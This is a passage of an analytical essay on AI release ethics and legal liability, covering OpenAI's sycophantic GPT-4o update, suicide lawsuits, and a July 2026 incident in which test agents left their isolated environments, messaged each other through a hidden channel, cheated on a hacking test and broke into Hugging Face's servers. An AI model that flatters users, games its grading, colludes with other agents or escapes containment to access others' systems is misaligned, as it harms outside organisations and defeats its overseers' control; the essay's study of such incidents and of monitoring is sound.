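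OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the existing signals and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 30 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 6.8 to 6.2. At 50 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6. OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave each signal, but it believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

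The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't catch the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | It measured approval, which flattery tends to raise |
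| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of the testing, and managers gave more weight to the good figures |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the release | They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company had around 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

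The correction was fast, but it only partly supports the claim that some failures appear only in wide use. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company could have built a test for it beforehand, as it promised to do afterwards. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). A larger trial scored by thumbs-up ratings would probably have made the update look even better.

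OpenAI also admitted that it had not foreseen a year earlier how much people would come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This admission supports staged release more strongly, because testers can look for failures in the uses they know about but can't easily discover what the public will use a product for.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, to announce small updates, and in some cases to test new versions first with volunteer users.

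### Later corrections and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some of these users had grown attached to GPT-4o's people-pleasing style.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company also expanded access to crisis lines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It estimated that ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm now fell short of its own standards 65 percent less often. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 52 percent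 fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though other companies could still build products on it. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had the qualities people liked in it. The company did not give safety as a reason.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the other lawsuits

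Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents brought the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that over months of conversations GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

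Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. The rollback then returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. If his parents are right about the model, OpenAI corrected the fault that users noticed but left a more serious one in place.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer that November, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. It also argued that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively and left out important facts about his mental health and circumstances. In the filing, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and relied on the user agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told PC Gamer that the company was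 trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam.

The hundred referrals are evidence that the safeguards often worked. They don't rule out harm from other replies, and a harmful reply wouldn't by itself prove that ChatGPT changed what happened. The argument about misuse seems weaker, because OpenAI tests its models' answers to questions about suicide before release and so expects some users to raise the subject.

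In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a judge was assigned. The lawyers who requested the coordination allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or warnings, and that its design encouraged dependence through flattery, a human-like manner, a lasting memory of intimate details and constant availability. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The complaints' allegations about ChatGPT's part in the deaths remain unproven. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the families' lawyers, at a hearing in July, expected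 the number of cases to reach 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

A central dispute is whether product liability applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy who died by suicide after using another company's chatbot. The court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. It also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. But the ruling came early, on whether the case could continue, and doesn't bind California's courts. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over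 content supplied by others.

Some of the people harmed never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's lawsuit go ahead, ruling only that a separate state court case didn't block it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

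Other families are suing over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they allege public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the attacker's account to the authorities, and that OpenAI disputes this. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, according to Edelson PC, and Altman has apologised.

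Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. This accusation fits staged release rather well, because a company that defends early release by saying it can't find every fault beforehand will have trouble explaining why it assured customers that the product was safe.

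One of the newest cases involves a death that occurred after most of the corrections. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI's October update and two months after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas with him and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court accepts this account, the later model would be partly responsible for his death, even if it was safer on average.

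### A falling rate and a rising total

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at about 1.2 million people a week.

The number who receive a bad reply depends on three quantities:

people who receive a bad reply = weekly users × share showing signs of risk × chance of a bad reply

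OpenAI has published how much the last quantity changed but not its level in ordinary use. The table uses an assumed starting level of 2 percent and keeps the share at risk at 0.15 percent throughout.

| | Weekly users | People showing signs of risk | Chance of a bad reply | People who receive one each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 200 million | 300,000 | 2% | 6,000 |
| Improved system, four times the users | 800 million | 1,200,000 | 1% | 12,000 |
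| Further 65% improvement, same users | 800 million | 1,200,000 | 0.35% | 4,200 |

Between the first row and the second, the chance that a person at risk receives a bad reply halves, but the number of people who receive one doubles. The company can truthfully report a large improvement even though twice as many families have had a relative harmed.

After a 65 percent improvement, use would have to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9, before the weekly number of bad replies returned to its earlier level. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to about 800 million in October, so the October update probably reduced the weekly number as well as the rate. If OpenAI's estimate is right and the share of users at risk didn't change, the weekly number fell by about 60 percent that autumn. The cumulative total since launch still grew.

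There are reasons to be cautious about these figures even before using them to judge OpenAI. The company warns that signs of suicidal intent are rare and hard to detect, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people wrongly. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce 800,000 false cases a week, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The detector would also miss people who hide their distress. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The same person may show signs of risk in many weeks, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would greatly overstate the number of people involved.

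The figures also can't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive many messages about suicide. A reply that breaks OpenAI's guidelines may do no harm, and a person may die by suicide even if every reply followed them. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare what happened over time to similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions.

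The same gap in the evidence makes any benefit hard to measure. Some people may have called a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it, or told it something they couldn't tell anyone else. They don't appear in court records, and nobody can say how many of them would otherwise have died. Anyone arguing that the lives saved offset the harm, as with self-driving cars, would have no figure comparable to the measured crash rates that the forecast for cars starts from.

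### Release as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, offers a way to judge a release without knowing whether it will do more good than harm. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to assess its risks and benefits. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, even if nobody calls it one.

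Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction. Van de Poel prefers gradual introduction with careful monitoring, which is close to what AI companies say they do. But he adds 16 conditions adapted from the ethics of medical research, which he treats as duties that stronger moral reasons can override.

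**Other ways of learning.** Before relying on public use to reveal risks, a company should exhaust other reasonable ways of finding them. The April update fails this condition because OpenAI had no release test for a fault its staff had discussed. Researchers can also test how chatbots answer questions about suicide without involving anyone in distress. A RAND study of ChatGPT and two rival chatbots, published the day the Raines sued, found that all three needed further refinement (Fortune, 2025). Long conversations are harder to imitate, and OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in them. Some learning from real use may therefore be unavoidable.

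**Gradual scaling.** GPT-2 took nine months to go from its smallest version to its largest, while the April update went from a small trial to everyone in two days. As with drugs, a small trial can miss rare harm. On the assumptions in the table, a week's trial of the early system with 100,000 people would include 150 who show signs of risk, of whom 3 would receive a bad reply. If an update doubled the danger, the expected number would be 6, but an unchanged system would produce 6 or more by chance about one time in twelve. With a million people, doubling the danger would raise the expected number from 30 to 60, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Someone would have to review the conversations of about 1,500 people, which is manageable for a company whose clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies for the October update. A million people is only 0.2 percent of the users ChatGPT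 had in April 2025. The need to learn from real use can therefore justify a large trial, but not giving an update to 500 million people within two days.

OpenAI monitored user feedback closely enough to notice sycophancy within days, but it published its first estimates of suicidal conversations almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. Those estimates measure replies, not what happened to people afterwards. Better monitoring would intrude on private conversations, a drawback that van de Poel recognises. People might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew that staff could read their messages or call the police. A company that monitors more will also face harder decisions about when to intervene. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, are partly about a company that allegedly saw a danger and didn't act on it.

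**Ability to stop.** Developers can withdraw hosted chatbots quickly, and one rollback took only about 24 hours. But GPT-4o's return in August 2025 resembles Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale. By the time OpenAI tried to withdraw the model, so many users depended on it that the company reversed its decision, and it did not finally withdraw the model until six months later. Van de Poel's condition is that a technology should not become locked in, as power stations and roads can be. Users' attachment can lock in a chatbot too. Removing a model abruptly may also hurt the people most attached to it, which is an argument for preventing the dependence.

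Van de Poel doubts that the individual consent required in medicine can work for new technologies. A company often can't identify everyone at risk, one person's refusal could block a benefit to millions, and nobody can describe unknown risks. He asks instead that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that people be informed about it, have some influence over it and be able to leave it.

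The first two of his doubts apply less to chatbot users than to people living near a power station. OpenAI knows who has an account, and one person can refuse a new version without stopping others from using it. It could ask users before giving them an experimental model, as its promised trials with volunteers would. But the volunteers would probably be enthusiasts, so the trials might miss harm to isolated or distressed people. Recruiting people in crisis would raise worse problems, since they may be unable to weigh the risk. Users' consent also can't protect bystanders such as Soelberg's mother.

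Democratic approval is the condition that ChatGPT meets least, since no legislature or regulator approved its launch as an experiment on the public. Officials could approve the rules for testing updates, such as how quickly an update may be released to more users and what results must halt the release. This would address a company's possible objection that officials can't vote on every update when it makes five major ones in a year.

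Van de Poel wants dangers and benefits to be distributed fairly overall, and people to be compensated for harm that can't be reversed. He also wants vulnerable people to be excluded, given extra protection or given a particular share of the benefit. Most ChatGPT users get modest help with writing or schoolwork, while a small number, some of them children, may bear a severe risk. By early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had introduced software in most markets to estimate which users are under 18. It has not offered automatic compensation, as some clinical trials do, so bereaved families have to sue for it.

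A lonely teenager with no access to a therapist may have more to gain from a chatbot than most people do, which is a good reason to give vulnerable users extra protection rather than exclude them. But this argument assumes that the protection works. A company that relies on it should be able to show how its system behaves with distressed teenagers before offering the system to them.

The framework's weakest condition is probably the one about benefits. It requires only that social benefits be reasonable to expect, because precise forecasts are impossible for a new technology, so almost any useful chatbot would pass. The framework also doesn't specify how much one failure should count against several successes. Two people could accept all 16 conditions and still disagree about whether OpenAI's quick rollback makes up for its rushed release.

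## The July 2026 incidents: harm from models still under test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. By contrast, OpenAI had released the chatbots in the families' lawsuits, so a court can examine the product that each user received.

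### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company uses such tests to learn what its models can do and to decide which safeguards the released versions need. To measure the tested models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. The models worked as agents, taking many actions in a row without a person directing each one. OpenAI meant them to stay in isolated test environments, but they left, messaged each other and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers.

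| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission. In late May an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and an agent's messages to others |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident and repairs the affected system. Tests resume within days |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
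| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, and the company starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

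Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and some private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. Those customers had no connection with the test. The agents also entered an application that someone was running on Modal, another cloud company, and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI said that its own customers' data were not affected.

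OpenAI publicly called the break-in an unprecedented cyber incident and thanked Hugging Face for its help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. By August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

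Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company said its own monitoring detected the attack on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were inside another company's systems while they were there.

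### How common such incidents are

Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found that its models had affected three organisations. According to Axios, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

The British count is the most useful of these figures because it includes the number of runs. About 8 percent of the runs contained an unsanctioned action. Assuming the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 4.5 to 14 percent. At the observed rate, a developer that did ten similar runs would have a 57 percent chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action. This is not a rate of harm, because an unsanctioned action need not hurt anybody, and the rate may differ in tests that give models more or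 less opportunity to misbehave.

Anthropic's count of three organisations is hard to interpret without knowing the total number of runs. Three in a hundred runs would be much more alarming than three in a million. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. The state alleges that some of those agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. These figures alone don't show that OpenAI is many times more dangerous than Anthropic, because the companies may count incidents differently, and a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them.

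### The same model with and without its safeguards

OpenAI's prototype did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, according to Fortune (2026).

Public versions of GPT-5.6 Sol come with instructions, filters and automatic checks that OpenAI left out of the version used in the test. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Someone judging the released product could therefore rate it well while the same underlying model was attacking strangers in a test.

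In the earlier notation, testing had a small n_t and a very large h_t. If the hundredfold figure held generally, 10,000 test runs would carry as much risk as a million uses of the released system. The gap between a hacking test and ordinary use is probably even wider, since most customers never ask a model to hack anything.

OpenAI has responded partly by treating tests more like releases. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Drug trials have similar stopping rules, and this one lets OpenAI act on a near miss before anyone outside the company is hurt. OpenAI also paused some training of models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on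 hold, at what it described as significant cost.

### The September lawsuit

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but on 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did, in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious potential plaintiff, was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). He may have had commercial ties in mind. Hugging Face works with OpenAI and has received access to its models to improve its own defences, so it could easily lose more from a lawsuit than it would win.

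LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that, according to the complaint, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack.

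Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This limits what would be OpenAI's natural defence, that the agents did the hacking and nobody at the company told them to. A developer can still dispute what caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable, and can argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

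The section also doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which may be the hardest part of the case. LASST argues that the agents knew they had no permission, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As evidence about the agents, LASST cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. Courts often treat what an employee knows as known to the employer. But a model is not an employee or a legal person, and treating its reasoning as the company's knowledge would be a large step.

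The allegation about staff is more conventional. Someone at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May, and the company restarted its tests in July. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. If the court accepts that, the company will look badly organised rather than wilfully blind.

LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself, because the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which it sued, requires this of private groups challenging unlawful business practices. It argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. Staff time counts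 only if it goes towards dealing with the threat to the group's mission, and preparing a lawsuit doesn't qualify. OpenAI could answer that briefing regulators about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work. It could also argue that section 1714.46 refers to harm to the plaintiff, and that its agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. It is not asking for damages, which private plaintiffs can't obtain under the Unfair Competition Law. Whitmer told Axios he hopes an order will lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

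The ban on unauthorised access may achieve less than he hopes. Hacking is already illegal, though breaking a court order would expose OpenAI to further penalties. The word "knowingly" would also exclude what happened in July, when the company apparently didn't know what its agents were doing. An order requiring specific safeguards, such as monitoring every hacking test, would do more to prevent another break-in. Judges are often reluctant to supervise technical work in such detail, but OpenAI has already adopted much of what an order could require, so a judge could start from the company's own rules.

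OpenAI calls the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

### California's own case

On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI too. He doesn't have to show that the state lost money. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it tested its models and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean water or safe streets. The state wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer faces.

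Public nuisance suits this kind of harm better than product liability, which may not apply to a model that OpenAI never supplied to anyone. Under public nuisance, the state can challenge a dangerous practice without identifying a finished product or a defect in it. It is harder to show that risky testing inside one company interferes with a right of the general public, because most of the known intrusions affected particular organisations. However, the state can point to several victims, including the online library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

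The size of the fines would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The larger fine would be for false reassurance rather than for the break-ins themselves. Cruise was also penalized more for false reassurance than for the underlying harm.

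### Whether the test was careless

If Hugging Face sued, it could argue that OpenAI ran the test negligently. It would have a good deal of evidence, most of it from OpenAI. The company gave the agents a very hard task with reduced safeguards, saw signs of trouble in May, and resumed testing in July without understanding what had caused them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved any of 198 of them (22 percent). Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI had given the models no safe way to stop when a task seemed impossible, so some of them looked for answers elsewhere.

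The strongest point against OpenAI is probably that it didn't monitor these tests. It had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI calculated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The version available in July might have done worse, since the company had improved the monitor with knowledge of the incident. Even so, it seems unlikely that hundreds of agents discussing an attack would have gone unnoticed for days if OpenAI had been monitoring them.

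Suppose a break-in would cost outsiders $20 million, and spending $500,000 on monitoring would cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 2 percent. The expected loss would fall from $2 million to $400,000, so the monitoring would prevent $1.6 million of expected harm, more than three times what it costs. Under the Learned Hand formula, a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the developer installs it and a break-in happens anyway, it has taken reasonable care and owes the victims nothing.

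OpenAI could reply that it had tested its isolated environment and that the models got out through flaws nobody knew about. This defence is reasonable for most software failures, but it is weaker here because a test of hacking ability is meant to find out whether a model can discover unknown flaws, and a developer should expect that a model will sometimes succeed. Similar incidents at rival companies don't help OpenAI much either, as the tugboat case shows.

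Even if Hugging Face proved carelessness, it might not recover much money. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused it to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Hugging Face's main costs were presumably for investigation and repairs, and a court would have to decide whether an intruder who copies data and runs programs has damaged property. The computer-crime law does let a computer's owner recover the cost of checking what an intruder did, but Hugging Face would again have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

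### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the American Law Institute's summary of the law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common use.

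Testing the hacking ability of the most advanced models easily meets the second condition, because only a few companies and public institutes do it. The first condition is harder to meet, because the break-in exposed data and passwords but caused no reported physical harm. A court might find it met if a model under test disabled a hospital's equipment.

If OpenAI argues that no reasonable precaution could have contained the models, it avoids negligence but helps to show that the activity is abnormally dangerous. If it argues that monitoring would have prevented the break-in, as its own calculations suggest, it makes the activity look manageable but itself look careless. OpenAI has mostly taken the second position in public, so negligence seems the better description of this incident.

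In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for applying strict liability to the development of advanced AI, with extra damages when a small harm reveals the risk of one too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose that for every disaster costing $10 billion more than a developer could pay, there are 1,000 small incidents with the same cause. Adding $10 million to the damages in each small incident would make developers pay for the disaster in advance. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" describes the kind of event Weil had in mind. But the right addition depends on the ratio of small incidents to disasters, which nobody knows. If there were 100,000 small incidents for each disaster, it would be only $100,000.

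The Future of Life Institute, which published the product liability bill discussed earlier, also has a model bill that takes nearly the opposite approach, reserving strict liability for harm above a catastrophic threshold. This spares developers from paying for minor accidents that weren't their fault, but people with smaller losses still have to prove negligence. Hugging Face would presumably gain nothing from the bill. A threshold also gives a developer little reason to learn from near misses unless the developer believes one could have become a catastrophe, and a developer that believed this would probably have been careful already.

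### Whether strict liability would discourage useful tests

A developer can defend its tests by arguing that they make released models safer. If a company doesn't know that its model can break into servers, it will release the model with weaker filters and leave criminals to discover the ability. Making testing expensive could therefore increase total harm.

In the example above, the monitored test costs the developer $500,000 and exposes outsiders to $400,000 of expected harm. Suppose the test finds faults that would otherwise cause $3 million of harm after release, and people injured after release could prove carelessness one time in five. The table compares what the developer can expect to pay.

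| Liability rule | If it tests first | If it releases without testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence at both stages | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | Testing |
| Strict liability for tests, negligence after release | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | Releasing without testing |
| Strict liability at both stages | $0.9 million | $3 million | Testing |

Strict liability discourages the test only in the middle row, where the developer pays for all the harm from testing but only a fifth of the harm from skipping it. A legislature that wanted developers to pay for every injury caused by a test should therefore also make them pay for every injury caused by the released model. The developer has the strongest reason to test in the bottom row, where the outsiders also receive their $400,000. Under negligence the developer still tests, by a narrow margin, but the outsiders bear the $400,000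 loss themselves.

The safety argument is also weaker than it looks in the July case. OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype, so testing it could not directly show which safeguards a product needed, although it may have given early warning of what later models would do. The break-in added nothing to the measurement. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and doing so did not improve their scores.

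Self-driving cars have to be tested on public roads at some point, because people will use them there, but a hacking test doesn't need access to strangers' computers. A developer may have to remove the filters that make a model refuse to hack, since otherwise the test would measure the filters instead of the model. It can still keep the monitors, because watching a model doesn't prevent it from completing the task. Isolating tests more completely would make them somewhat less realistic, but developers who want realism can build realistic targets of their own or ask another organisation for permission to use its systems.

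### Whether liability discourages disclosure

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the basis for AI liability, but warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. LASST's lawsuit shows how it could discourage disclosure. Much of the suit's account of the break-in comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent report, both published on 26 August. If OpenAI had published less, LASST would have had less to quote, and a lawyer might well advise another developer to write less down. The attorney general complains that OpenAI later answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling.

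This is a serious problem, but it doesn't clearly favour negligence over strict liability. In a negligence case, a memo showing that staff knew about a danger can decide the outcome. Under strict liability the developer pays whether or not it knew, so the memo matters much less, and knowing about the danger helps the developer avoid the next payment. Negligence also penalises a company that should have investigated and didn't, but it is difficult for a court to tell that the company should have investigated when only the company understands its tests. Ramakrishnan's warning may be more persuasive as an objection to large damages of any kind.

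One remedy is to make reporting compulsory, so that a developer can't protect itself by keeping quiet. Whether this works depends on how likely someone else is to discover the incident. Suppose a developer would owe $10 million if it disclosed a break-in. If it hid the break-in, it would have a 20 percent chance of being found out and owing the $10 million plus a penalty for hiding it. Hiding has a lower expected cost unless the penalty is at least $40 million. If the law reduced the amount owed to $4 million for developers that report promptly, a penalty of $10 million would be enough.

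Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but the chance of discovery can be much lower elsewhere. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. A reporting duty would help most with quieter intrusions like that one. Yet *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's announcement, would require reports only of events outside structured testing. A developer could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a structured test and so didn't have to be reported.

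Lawmakers could also limit the use of some disclosures in court. The federal rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence helps only to a limited extent, because many American courts apply it to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it. The law on transport accidents goes further. It bars the NTSB's reports from civil trials but lets victims use the underlying facts. A similar rule for independent investigations of AI incidents would let a group like METR write frankly, while victims could still demand the developer's logs.

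Protecting developers who report promptly is harder to defend when it reduces what victims receive. If Hugging Face's compensation fell because OpenAI had reported promptly, Hugging Face would lose money to support a rule that makes everyone else safer. American pilots have a better arrangement. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the flying rules to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An equivalent rule for AI tests would excuse developers from fines when they report that a model left its environment and harmed nobody, but keep them fully liable when it breaks into someone else's computers. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had good reason to report what its staff saw in late May, more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

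## The EU AI Act's line between research and the market

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 mainly to regulate AI as a product. Most duties begin when a company offers an AI system on the European market or starts using it there, and most earlier research and testing is exempt. A developer can therefore injure people while developing a safe product without breaking the Act, though it may break other laws. The main exceptions are for tests on the public and for the most capable models. Since the July 2026 break-ins, lawyers have argued about how far those exceptions go.

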